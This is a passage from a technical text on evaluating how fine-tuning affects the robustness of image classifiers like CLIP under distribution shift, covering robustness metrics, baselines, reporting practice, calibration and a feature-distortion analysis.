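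Effective robustness is measured against a baseline. The ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 of Hwang and colleagues, whose accuracies are in the earlier table of shifted test sets, can provide a rough one. One model gives only one point on the baseline, so the slope must be assumed. The simplest choice is $w = 1$, which means that the shift multiplies every model's odds of a correct answer by the same factor. The transformer's odds fall from 3.81 on ImageNet (79.2%) to 1.98 on ImageNet-V2 (66.4%), a factor of 0.519. The fine-tuned CLIP model scored 75.9% on ImageNet, or odds of 3.15. Multiplying by 0.519 gives odds of 1.63, or a predicted accuracy of 62.0% on ImageNet-V2. Its actual accuracy was 64.7%, so $\rho$ is +2.7 percentage points. The same steps give the rest of the table, in which each arrow runs from the zero-shot model to the fine-tuned one.

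| Test set | Accuracy | Relative robustness | Baseline prediction | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 55.9 → 64.7 | +8.8 | 47.3 → 62.0 | +8.6 → +2.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 69.3 → 57.0 | −12.3 | 21.8 → 33.6 | +47.5 → +23.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 42.3 → 39.8 | −2.5 | 15.0 → 24.3 | +27.3 → +15.5 |
| ObjectNet | 44.5 → 39.5 | −5.0 | 18.3 → 28.9 | +26.2 → +10.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 31.4 → 20.0 | −11.4 | no single line | none |

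On ImageNet-V2 the two measures point in opposite directions. The model became 8.8 points more accurate, yet its effective robustness fell by 5.9 points. The reason is that

$$\rho(f') - \rho(f) = \tau(f') - \left[\beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f')) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f))\right]$$

Fine-tuning raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 12.5 points, and the baseline predicts that such an increase would come with a 14.7-point gain on ImageNet-V2. The model gained only 8.8 points there. This gain is its relative robustness, which measures whether fine-tuning helped or hurt accuracy on new photographs. The 5.9-point shortfall is the drop in effective robustness, or how much of CLIP's unusual advantage over ImageNet-trained networks was lost. Averaged over the four sets with a baseline, relative robustness is −2.8 points, and effective robustness falls from about 27 points to 13.

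These values depend on the fitted line. On ImageNet-Sketch, the line predicts 15.0% at the zero-shot model's ImageNet accuracy, close to the roughly 14% that the 2023 study of near-duplicates estimated for an ImageNet-trained network matched to its own CLIP model. But a line for ImageNet-R can also be fitted through three supervised transformers from Hwang and colleagues' table, two of which were pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k. That line has a slope of 2.1 instead of 1, and it gives an effective robustness of +58.9 for the zero-shot model and +27.7 for the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning removed about half of the advantage on both lines, but the zero-shot model's effective robustness differs by more than 11 points between them. Both lines also extrapolate well below 79%, the accuracy of the weakest model used to fit them. Fitting the line to dozens of models that span the whole range,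 as Taori and colleagues did, avoids most of this uncertainty.

### Models with different training data

The baseline has a deeper problem when the models being compared were trained on different data. For zero-shot CLIP, ImageNet accuracy is ID accuracy only by convention. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) trained some models on ImageNet and others on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned pictures. They made an ID test set for each source, labeling the YFCC pictures by matching captions to ImageNet class names. The YFCC models mostly appeared more robust on ImageNet-V2 when ImageNet was the ID set, and the ImageNet models did when the YFCC test set was used instead. A model scores low on an ID set that does not match its training data, so the baseline predicts low accuracy under shift,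 and the model looks robust when it exceeds that prediction.

Their repair is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies at once:

$$\beta(x, y) = \mathrm{expit}(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the model's accuracies on the two ID sets, so the baseline is a plane instead of a line. Shi and colleagues fitted it on models trained on each source and on mixtures of the two. For ImageNet and LAION models tested on ImageNet-R, the $R^2$ of the fit rose from 0.216 with one ID set to 0.982 with two, and the average prediction error fell from 9.2 points to 1.3. The average effective robustness of the LAION models fell from about 6 points to zero. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models generally have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers.

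This finding means that a model's accuracy on sketches is about what one would expect from its accuracy on ImageNet and LAION together. But LAION contains many drawings, and if its held-out images do too, the LAION score partly measures accuracy on drawings. Shi and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, which is that their method assumes the two in-distribution sets are closer to each other than to the shifted sets.

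The choice of baseline also matters for fine-tuning. With ImageNet as the only ID set, the zero-shot LAION models averaged +6.0 points of effective robustness, and versions fine-tuned on ImageNet in the ordinary way averaged −1.3. With both ImageNet and LAION as ID sets, the averages were 0.0 and +2.0. Fine-tuning therefore appeared to reduce effective robustness by about seven points under the first baseline and raise it by two under the second, though these differences are approximate because the groups are not matched pairs. The change would make sense if fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered accuracy on LAION images. The fitted plane would then predict lower accuracy for the model on every shifted test set, so forgetting would count as lower ID accuracy instead of lost robustness.

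For this reason, the two-set measure suits comparisons between pretrained models, and relative robustness suits measuring the effect of fine-tuning on one of them. The two-set measure also requires knowing the training data. OpenAI has not released CLIP's, so the measure does not apply directly to the model in the worked example. Shi and colleagues are unsure what counts as the training distribution of a model made by averaging weights, and they draw no firm conclusion about such models.

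### Averages over several sets

Hwang and colleagues use relative robustness to score a fine-tuned model on many shifts at once. Their benchmark has eight shifted versions of ImageNet. They fine-tune on one of them, test on the other seven, and call the average change the robustness improvement score:

$$RI_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\left(A_i^{(j)} - A_{\mathrm{pre}}^{(j)}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of sets, $A_i^{(j)}$ is the accuracy on set $j$ after fine-tuning on set $i$, and $A_{\mathrm{pre}}^{(j)}$ is the accuracy on set $j$ before fine-tuning. The mRI is the mean of $RI_i$ over all eight choices of fine-tuning set.

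An average like this can hide losses. Ordinary fine-tuning of the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 had an mRI of +1.3, but its $RI$ was +5.9 after fine-tuning on ImageNet-C and −4.0 after fine-tuning on ImageNet-A. The +5.9 may also be inflated, because ImageNet-C, ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing all alter the same ImageNet validation pictures, so a model tuned on one of them has already seen the contents of the other two.

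Which test sets are included in the average also explains much of the disagreement over how much ordinary fine-tuning lowers the OOD accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32. Kim and colleagues' OOD average fell by 4.5 points, while the average in Chopra and colleagues' summary table fell by only 0.85, from 57.44% to 56.59%. The changes on each set, in points, are as follows.

| Test set | Kim and colleagues | Chopra and colleagues |
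|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | +8.8 | +7.3 |
| ImageNet-R | −12.3 | −8.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −2.5 | +1.9 |
| ObjectNet | −5.0 | not tested |
| ImageNet-A | −11.4 | −10.2 |
| Eight data sets with other classes | not tested | −2.1 |

Kim and colleagues average the first five rows. Chopra and colleagues leave ImageNet-A out of their OOD average. Their 56.59% is the mean of two averages, one over the first three rows and one over eight data sets of cars, flowers, pets, textures and other subjects. Those eight data sets have their own class lists, so they do not test distribution shift in the sense used here.

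The 3.6-point gap between the two results has three parts. Dropping ObjectNet and ImageNet-A from Kim and colleagues' average reduces the loss from 4.5 points to 2.0. On the remaining three data sets, Chopra and colleagues' model gained 0.4 points, so differences in training and testing account for 2.4 points of the gap. Adding the eight other data sets turns that 0.4-point gain into a 0.85-point loss.

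Differences in testing explain little of the 2.4-point gap, because the two groups' scores for the untuned model are within a point of each other on all three sets. Differences in training are the more likely cause. Chopra and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored a point lower on ImageNet (74.9% against 75.9%) and lost less on renditions, as one would expect if fine-tuning had changed it less. Both groups tested on ImageNet-A, and their losses there were nearly the same. Both headline figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the 0.85 would not learn that the model had lost 8 points on renditions and 10 on difficult photographs.

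### The Pareto frontier and the area under it

Another approach keeps both accuracies and considers only models on the Pareto frontier, which are those that no other model beats on both accuracy and robustness. The frontier depends on which models are compared. In Kim and colleagues' figures, zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/32 is more accurate under shift and the fine-tuned model is more accurate on ImageNet, so both are on the frontier when only those two are compared. The model that averages their weights beats both on both measures, so adding it to the comparison leaves it as the only model on the frontier.

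Li and colleagues drew such frontiers for accuracy and adversarial accuracy, using checkpoints from the whole fine-tuning run, not just the final model. To score each of seven fine-tuning methods with a single number, they extended the two ends of its frontier and computed the area it encloses. A larger area means better trade-offs are available.

Suppose that a run passes through a checkpoint with 80% accuracy and 25% adversarial accuracy, and ends at 90% and 10%. If a straight line joins the two points and the ends extend to the axes, the area is

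$$0.80 \times 0.25 + 0.10 \times \frac{0.25 + 0.10}{2} \approx 0.22$$

The final model alone would enclose an area of only $0.90 \times 0.10 = 0.09$. The earlier checkpoint supplies most of the area, but a team that deploys the final model gets no benefit from that checkpoint. The measure therefore describes what a method could achieve with a well-chosen stopping point.

The area also grows with the number of checkpoints, because a frontier keeps the best results, including the lucky ones. Comparisons are fair only between methods with the same number of evaluations. Choosing the checkpoints on validation images and measuring the frontier on separate test images removes most of the effect of luck. Areas from different papers or data sets are not comparable, because the area also depends on the test data and on how one extends the ends of the frontier.

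### The harmonic mean

Chopra and colleagues sum up each model in one number, the harmonic mean of its ID, OOD and adversarial averages:

$$H = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}} + \dfrac{1}{\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}} + \dfrac{1}{\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{adv}}}}$$

Their own method, GRACE, which includes adversarial training, has averages of 74.21, 57.01 and 22.44. The harmonic mean is $3 / (0.01348 + 0.01754 + 0.04456) = 39.69$, as in their table, and the ordinary mean is 51.2.

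The smallest term has the most influence on $H$. Here that is the adversarial average, which supplies 59% of the sum of reciprocals. Raising it by one point would raise $H$ by about 1.0, while one more point of ID accuracy would add only 0.1. Even with perfect ID and OOD accuracy, $H$ would be only 46.5 if the adversarial average stayed at 22.44. The measure therefore favours models trained against attacks. TeCoA, one of the adversarial training methods in the comparison, has 22 points less ID accuracy and 19 points less OOD accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning, but its $H$ is higher, at 29.2 compared with 21.0. A harmonic mean suits a team that would reject any model with one very low score, but it misleads a team that isn't concerned about attacks.

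The ranking also depends on what goes into the adversarial average. A model with zero adversarial accuracy should have an $H$ of zero, but untuned CLIP scores 20.46 despite 0.00% accuracy on attacked ImageNet images. The table's figures show that the adversarial average is the mean of four numbers: adversarial accuracy on ImageNet, on the three shifted sets and on the eight other data sets, and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet-A and a similar set called ImageNet-A-Plus. The fourth number involves no attack, and it accounts for all of CLIP's adversarial average of 8.82. Without it, $H$ would fall to about zero for CLIP and the five models fine-tuned without adversarial training, but would stay at 39.6 for GRACE.

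The same rule reproduces ten of the table's eleven adversarial averages to within a hundredth of a point. The exception is ordinary fine-tuning, which is 8.95 in the table but 6.45 under the rule. Using 6.45 would lower its $H$ from 21.01 to 16.1, moving it from above the untuned model to below it. A combined score should be printed with its components so that readers can check the arithmetic and apply their own weights.

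### What to report

For each shifted set, a team should give the accuracy before and after fine-tuning and the change between them, with an interval for the change. Both models see the same images, so the right calculation uses the images on which they disagree. If fine-tuning gains $n_+$ images that the starting model had wrong and loses $n_-$ that it had right, out of $n$, then

$$\tau = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{n_+ + n_- - \frac{(n_+ - n_-)^2}{n}}$$

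If a model corrects 1,000 of its predecessor's errors on 10,000 images and makes 600 new ones, its accuracy improves by 4.0 points, with a standard error of 0.4. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of about 0.7. When only published accuracies are available, assuming independence is the cautious choice. For Chopra and colleagues' gain of 0.4 points over three shifted sets, this gives a standard error of about 0.3, so the gain could easily be zero. The loss of 8 points on ImageNet-R is far larger than any such error.

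These intervals cover the choice of test images but not the randomness of training. The order of the images and the starting values of any new layer differ from run to run, so a team should repeat the whole fine-tuning with at least three random seeds and report every result, or the mean and the range. Kim and colleagues and Chopra and colleagues both report one accuracy per model and test set. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch for some of their models and lowered it for others, and without repeated runs nobody can tell how much of that difference is due to chance.

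Reporting a single point also hides the choice of when to stop training. Li and colleagues measured adversarial accuracy every 50 steps for the first 700 steps and less often after that, which let them detect the peak near step 400. They measured accuracy under natural shift less often, every 200 steps for the first 1,000. Checking once per epoch would be too infrequent for models that converge within a few epochs. A plot of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, with one dot per checkpoint, shows whether robustness is still rising, has levelled off or is falling when training ends.

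Methods with an adjustable setting also need a curve over that setting, which in weight averaging is the share given to the fine-tuned model. Kim and colleagues report 76.6% on ImageNet for the averaged ViT-B/32 and a mean of 61.3% on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Chopra and colleagues report 70.2% and 56.1% for the same method and architecture. These two results don't show whether the second group's fine-tuned model was weaker or whether they mixed the weights in a different proportion. Curves from both groups covering every proportion from 0 to 1 would show this. Curves also allow a fair comparison of methods by their OOD accuracy at the same ID accuracy.

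Reports of effective robustness should include the baseline models and their training data, the scale (logit or probit), the fitted slope and intercept, the quality of the fit, and the classes used to compute in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Other teams can then compare their own models against the same line.

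## Checking what ordinary fine-tuning has cost

Ordinary fine-tuning means training on the new images with the usual loss and keeping the result, without any step that protects accuracy under shift. The effect on that accuracy has varied in published results, so a team has to measure it for each model. CLIP models tuned on ImageNet have usually lost accuracy on several shifted sets, while the supervised network that Li and colleagues tuned on DomainNet gained accuracy under shift.

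### The 2021 experiments

Most of the evidence that ordinary fine-tuning reduces robustness comes from three 2021 papers. They are dated, since they used the first CLIP models and older convolutional networks, but later results agree on the main points.

Radford and colleagues made the smallest change, freezing CLIP's encoder and fitting a regularised logistic regression to its features on the ImageNet training set. This raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain they equate with about three years of progress on that benchmark. Average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose 5.8 points on ImageNet-V2 and barely moved on two sets of video frames. It fell 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on the sketches, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on the renditions in ImageNet-R, an average loss of 3.3 points across those four datasets.

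They also trained the new layer on 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 labelled images per class. With 16 images per class, it matched the ImageNet accuracy of the zero-shot classifier, which is built from class names, but was less robust under shift. Its effective robustness fell further with more images. Part of the robustness gap may come from the method, since the logistic regression did not start from the class-name classifier and had to learn 1,000 classes from a few photographs each.

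Wortsman and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same model, CLIP ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel images, and added full fine-tuning. The table gives their accuracies in per cent.

| Test set | Zero-shot | New final layer only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 |
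| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 |

Training the final layer raised accuracy by 8.6 points on ImageNet and lowered it by 0.8 points under shift. Training the encoder as well added one more point on ImageNet but lowered accuracy under shift by another 4.0, with more than half of that extra loss on ImageNet-A. If a team's shifted images resemble the average of these five sets, full fine-tuning is more accurate overall than linear probing only when fewer than a fifth of the images are shifted. Comparing the fully tuned model only with the zero-shot one hides this, because the gain from training the final layer offsets the accuracy lost under shift by training the encoder.

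The learning rate mattered as much as the choice of weights. On the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16, Wortsman and colleagues found that raising it from $10^{-7}$ to $3 \cdot 10^{-5}$ increased accuracy by 5 points on ImageNet and reduced it by 8 under shift. Two runs of ten epochs (passes through the training set), at $3 \cdot 10^{-6}$ and $3 \cdot 10^{-5}$, finished within 0.3 points of each other on ImageNet but as much as 8 points apart under shift. For two models with about 80% accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, a difference of 0.3 points is barely larger than its standard error, about 0.25 points if their errors are independent. One of two such runs may therefore score higher on ImageNet by chance. Stronger data augmentation (more random alteration of the training images) produced similar trends.

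### How effective robustness fades during training

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tested models after every epoch instead of only at the end. Most of their models were BiT networks, large ResNets with supervised pretraining on up to 300 million images from Google's internal JFT collection. During fine-tuning on ImageNet, effective robustness rose, peaked and then declined. By the end of training it had disappeared on ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from random weights had almost no effective robustness at any point.

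Effective robustness fell while the models' ID and OOD accuracy were both still rising, so anyone tracking only OOD accuracy would have missed the decline.

Their fitted baseline for ImageNet-V2 has a slope of 0.9225 and an intercept of −0.4896 on the logit scale. We can use it to check whether the CLIP models in the table behaved the same way. The zero-shot model scored 70.5% against a predicted 64.7%, an effective robustness of +5.8 points. With a new final layer, the model scored 75.8% against a predicted 75.5%, and with all weights trained, it scored 76.8% against a predicted 76.9%. Full fine-tuning raised ImageNet-V2 accuracy by 6.3 points but eliminated the effective robustness. On the same baseline, the ViT-B/32 from the earlier worked example has an effective robustness of +5.5 points before fine-tuning and +0.9 after. The one-model baseline gave higher values, +8.6 and +2.7, but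 a similar drop.

When Andreassen and colleagues tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy had dropped from 69% to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the training kept ImageNet accuracy at 63% but preserved no more of the model's effective robustness than tuning on CIFAR-10 alone. Remembering the pretraining classes was therefore not enough to prevent the loss of robustness. Forgetting could still be why CLIP gets worse at drawings, because the pictures mixed into training and those used for testing were all photographs.

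The other experiment compared the models' mistakes. Standard ImageNet networks largely fail on the same pictures, and 4.8% of the test images were misclassified by every standard network in the comparison. The best BiT model, stopped at its peak, got 237 of these right, about one in ten. After training to convergence, its pattern of right and wrong answers resembled that of the standard networks. Fine-tuning seems to have increased the number of images the model classified correctly while making that set of images more conventional.

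### Newer backbones

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, ran a broader check on 55 pretrained models that others had fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest has a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image–text pairs. They compared each model with a line fitted to 78 networks trained from scratch. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-V2, the best of the 55 had 1.80 points, compared with 5.8 for the zero-shot CLIP model above, so more pretraining data and larger networks have not changed what Andreassen and colleagues saw on that set. We can't calculate how much effective robustness each model lost in fine-tuning, because the comparison did not include scores from before tuning.

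Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly test older networks, such as the CLIP ViT-B/32 that Chopra and colleagues used. The accuracy these networks lost on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A is evidence that CLIP's loss is repeatable, but weak evidence about the newest models. Pretraining on more data does not in itself prevent such losses. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned models on small shifted datasets instead of ImageNet, those pretrained on large datasets showed strong forgetting.

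### The DomainNet result

The main evidence against a general loss of robustness comes from the DomainNet half of Li and colleagues' study. They fine-tuned their transformer on one of the six styles at a time, with each of seven methods, and tested it on styles it had not seen. OOD accuracy levelled off below ID accuracy and then stayed nearly flat. The tuning was not especially gentle, since their learning rate for full fine-tuning was $10^{-4}$, more than three times the rate at which Wortsman and colleagues' CLIP model lost accuracy. However, rates are not exactly comparable across training set-ups.

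The OOD number is less clear, because the paper does not state how it combines the results on several unseen styles. It seems unlikely to be a plain mean of the five accuracies. Models tuned on infographics score 73% on average, and their unseen styles include quick drawings, on which Son and colleagues measured only 12.1% for zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/32. If the infographic models did equally badly there, they would have to average 88% on photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches. Models tuned on quick drawings also score higher (72%) than models tuned on photographs (64%), the opposite of what plain accuracy on the remaining styles would likely show. The numbers may still rank the methods correctly, but they are not a reliable estimate of the share of new images that a deployed model would classify correctly.

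Li and colleagues also compare methods by the peak accuracy of each run, so a model that reached 73% and stayed there has the same entry as one that later fell to 65%. The published curves suggest that the difference was small for models tuned on clip art and on photographs. Both ID and OOD accuracy slipped a little after convergence, which they attribute to overfitting, not to a conflict between the two. For the other four styles, the peaks alone cannot show whether accuracy fell later. Testing was also sparse by then, at intervals of 2,000 steps after the first 1,000 steps and up to 20,000 near the end of long runs.

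### Why the results differ

The difference in pretrained models explains most of the disagreement. CLIP could already classify the new classes before fine-tuning, but Li and colleagues' transformer could not. A fairer reference for a model like theirs is a linear probe on its frozen features. By that comparison, full fine-tuning helped, reaching 73% under shift on their scale, while linear probing reached 61%, the lowest of the seven methods. On CLIP the order was reversed, with 68.6% for full fine-tuning and 72.6% for linear probing.

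A likely reason is that ImageNet-21k consists mainly of photographs, so the encoder had to change to represent drawings and infographics well, whereas CLIP had already seen millions of drawings. This agrees with *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, which reports that full fine-tuning can do worse than linear probing under shift when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large.

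The task matters for the same reason. Zero-shot CLIP scored below 30% on the shifted parts of the WILDS wildlife and satellite tasks in Wortsman and colleagues' tests, so a model tuned for those tasks has little OOD accuracy to lose. Radford and colleagues report that zero-shot CLIP is also weak at distinguishing car models, flower species and aircraft variants. It reached 88% on handwritten digits, which were almost absent from its training data, and logistic regression on the raw pixels did better. Fine-tuning on labelled images will usually improve accuracy on such tasks, both in and out of distribution. It is most likely to reduce OOD accuracy where the zero-shot model is already good and the fine-tuning images cover only part of what it can do.

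The rest of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Andreassen and colleagues report a loss and Li and colleagues report none, but OOD accuracy rose in both studies. Andreassen and colleagues compared their models with other networks of equal ID accuracy, while Li and colleagues checked whether OOD accuracy rose along with ID accuracy. Li and colleagues did not compute effective robustness, so it is unclear whether their models lost an advantage as BiT did. Such a loss matters mainly to a team asking whether a better training method could have raised OOD accuracy further.

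### Which failures pretraining can repair

A fine-tuned model can do badly on shifted images even if fine-tuning hasn't destroyed anything. Cohen-Wang and colleagues separate two causes. The model may meet something absent from its fine-tuning data, such as night scenes after training on daytime photographs, or it may have learned a bias in that data. For example, if 90% of the cats in the training pictures are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, the model may use the background to tell them apart and fail on indoor dogs, even though it has seen some.

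They argue from logistic regression that pretraining can help only with the first of these. Take a linear classifier with weights $w$, images $x$ and labels $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The gradient of the logistic loss is

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \frac{y\,x}{1+e^{\,y\,w\cdot x}}$$

which is a weighted sum of the training images. If those images all lie in a subspace $W_{\mathrm{ref}}$ because some kinds of variation never occur in them, every training step also lies in that subspace. The part of $w$ that points outside it never changes. Provided that the loss has a minimum, training ends at

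$$\hat w = w^*_{\mathrm{ref}} + \mathrm{proj}_{W_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\perp}}\, w_{\mathrm{init}}$$

where $w^*_{\mathrm{ref}}$ depends only on the fine-tuning data and the second term is whatever the starting weights had outside the subspace. On images like those in the training data, every starting point leads to the same classifier. Only on images with new kinds of variation does pretraining make a difference.

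Fine-tuning a linear model leaves what the model learned in pretraining about other images unchanged, which is clearly not what happened to CLIP on ImageNet-R. A deep network is not linear, and full fine-tuning changes its features, so what it learned about other images is not guaranteed to survive. The theorem is more useful for its negative result, that pretraining cannot correct a bias in the fine-tuning data.

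Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by altering ImageNet and fine-tuning two pretrained ViT-B/32 models, one of them CLIP. In one version, they tinted the training pictures according to class, then broke that link in the test pictures. In another, they changed how common each class was. In both versions, the pretrained models had almost no effective robustness over a network trained from scratch, and making the biases stronger or weaker did not change this. The same models had a substantial advantage when the test pictures were upside down or had a tint that the training pictures lacked. They also divided ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R by whether each picture could pass for an ImageNet picture, and they report that the pattern seems to hold for natural shifts too.

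A team whose model fails because of a biased fine-tuning set should therefore fix the data before looking for a larger pretrained model. The set need not be large. In recognising hair colour in portraits, 64 carefully balanced examples from CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, gave a more robust model than the whole collection did. Pretraining supplied the general ability, and the small set avoided teaching the shortcut.

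### Confidence can get worse while accuracy improves

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of its predictions at 80% confidence should be correct. In a 2024 evaluation, CLIP models became more accurate after fine-tuning but less calibrated. This matters when a team uses confidence to decide which pictures a person should check. If the team accepts 1,000 predictions at 90% confidence without review, it expects about 100 mistakes. If only 750 of those predictions are correct, it misses 250.

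Wortsman and colleagues found a related change in the margin between a model's highest and second-highest class scores. CLIP with a newly trained final layer had wider margins than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet and narrower ones under distribution shift. Margins do not measure calibration, because they do not show whether predictions are correct. But a margin threshold chosen for the zero-shot model will pass a different mix of images after tuning.

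The usual measure is the expected calibration error. One sorts predictions into groups by confidence and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\left|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

where group $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ is the share of them that are correct and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ is their average confidence. It needs computing on the ID images and on each shifted set, before and after fine-tuning. Dividing all class scores by a constant chosen on ID validation images often lowers the error and leaves accuracy unchanged, because it does not alter which class scores highest. A constant that suits ID images may still be wrong for shifted ones, so the team should check the corrected model on both.

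### A diagnostic procedure

Before any training, the team uses its own code to score a CLIP-like model's zero-shot classifier on the ID validation images and on a shifted validation set. Published scores are a poor substitute. Wortsman and colleagues' scores for zero-shot ViT-L/14 differ from Radford and colleagues' by up to 0.9 points on a single test set, so a loss of less than a point against a published score means little. Class names also affect the baseline. Using ObjectNet's own names instead of ImageNet's raised zero-shot accuracy on ObjectNet by 2.3 points, and poorly chosen names make the loss from fine-tuning look smaller than it was. A supervised network with an untrained final layer has no zero-shot score, so the team fits a linear probe to its frozen features and uses the probe's scores as the baseline.

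The team then saves frequent checkpoints early on, for example ten during the first epoch, and one at the end of each later epoch. Averaging over the run, or keeping only its best point, would hide a late decline. At least two runs should differ tenfold in learning rate, because ID accuracy can be almost the same at both rates. A separate linear probe shows how much of any loss comes from changing the encoder.

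The team plots ID and OOD accuracy at each checkpoint against training step, with a separate OOD curve for each shifted set. The table lists the usual patterns.

| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| rises | rises as much as the baseline predicts | no sign of a cost |
| rises | rises, but less than the baseline predicts | the model is improving under shift and losing its advantage over ordinary networks |
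| rises | rises, peaks and then falls | later training is trading OOD for ID accuracy |
| rises | falls below the starting model early and stays there | the model is losing an ability it had before tuning |
| flat or falling | falls | overfitting, so stopping earlier costs nothing |

The starting model's score belongs on the plot as a horizontal line. Without it, the third and fourth patterns are easy to confuse when the first checkpoint comes late, since a CLIP model's score may already have dropped by then. A slight fall counts only if it is larger than the spread between random seeds.

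When a curve does fall, the team should look at which images the model newly gets wrong. It can sort them with a simple classifier trained to tell fine-tuning images from shifted ones, similar to the method Cohen-Wang and colleagues used. Errors on images that the classifier cannot tell from the fine-tuning data suggest a bias in that data, such as a background that correlates with the class. Errors on images that the classifier separates easily, and that the starting model classified correctly, should be attributed to fine-tuning.

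Finally, the team compares the selected checkpoint with the starting model, the linear probe and the lower-learning-rate run on the shifted test set, which was not used for selection. If the linear probe is within a point of the fully tuned model on ID images and several points better on shifted images, as with CLIP ViT-L/14, training the whole encoder was not worth it unless shifted images will be rare.

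## Choosing which weights to train

When Wortsman and colleagues trained the encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14 as well as its final layer, rather than the final layer alone, the model gained one point of accuracy on ImageNet and lost four under distribution shift. *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, a 2022 study from Stanford University, gives the best-known explanation, feature distortion, which starts with the new final layer.

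### How a random final layer damages good features

Fine-tuning an encoder for new classes usually involves adding a final layer with random weights. This layer's first scores are meaningless, so the loss is high, and the resulting gradients change the encoder along with the final layer. The encoder therefore adjusts its features to suit a layer that is still wrong. These adjustments mostly affect images like those in the training set. Features of other images change less, so they no longer match the final layer, which has been fitted to the altered features.

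A small example shows the effect. Suppose the correct output for an input $(x_1, x_2)$ is $x_1 + x_2$. The encoder computes $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and pretraining has set $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, the ideal values. The final layer multiplies this feature by a number $v$, which should be 1. In every training example, $x_2$ is zero.

Linear probing changes only $v$ and finds $v = 1$, which makes the model right everywhere. Full fine-tuning from $v = 0$ changes $v$ and $b_1$ together until $v b_1 = 1$. With very small training steps, $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1, so training stops at $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$. The model then fits the training data perfectly, but $b_2$ had no gradient and is still 1, so for the input $(0, 1)$ the model gives 0.79 instead of 1. If $v$ had started at 2, the model would have given 1.82.

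### The two-layer result

The Stanford team proved a general version of this for a network with two linear layers. The prediction for an input $x$ with $d$ numbers is $v^\top B x$, where $B$ turns the input into $k$ features and $v$ is the final layer. The training loss is the squared error over the training inputs, which form the rows of a matrix $X$, with correct outputs $Y$. Its gradient for the encoder is

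$$\nabla_B \hat L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

Each row of this gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs. Training can therefore change the features only along directions that occur in the training data, as with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' linear classifier.

The result needs several assumptions. Some ideal pair $B_\star, v_\star$ gives the correct output for every input, with $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$. The pretrained encoder $B_0$ lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of $B_\star$. The training inputs span a subspace $S$ that leaves more than $k$ directions uncovered, while the shifted inputs vary in all directions. Training takes infinitesimally small steps. Then, at every moment of fine-tuning, the error on shifted data satisfies

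$$\sqrt{L_{\mathrm{ood}}} \ge \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much the shifted inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. The cosine measures how much the directions that the pretrained features use, $R_0$, overlap with those missing from the training data, $S^\perp$. The quantity $\varphi$ measures how wrong the initial final layer $v_0$ is, with $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$.

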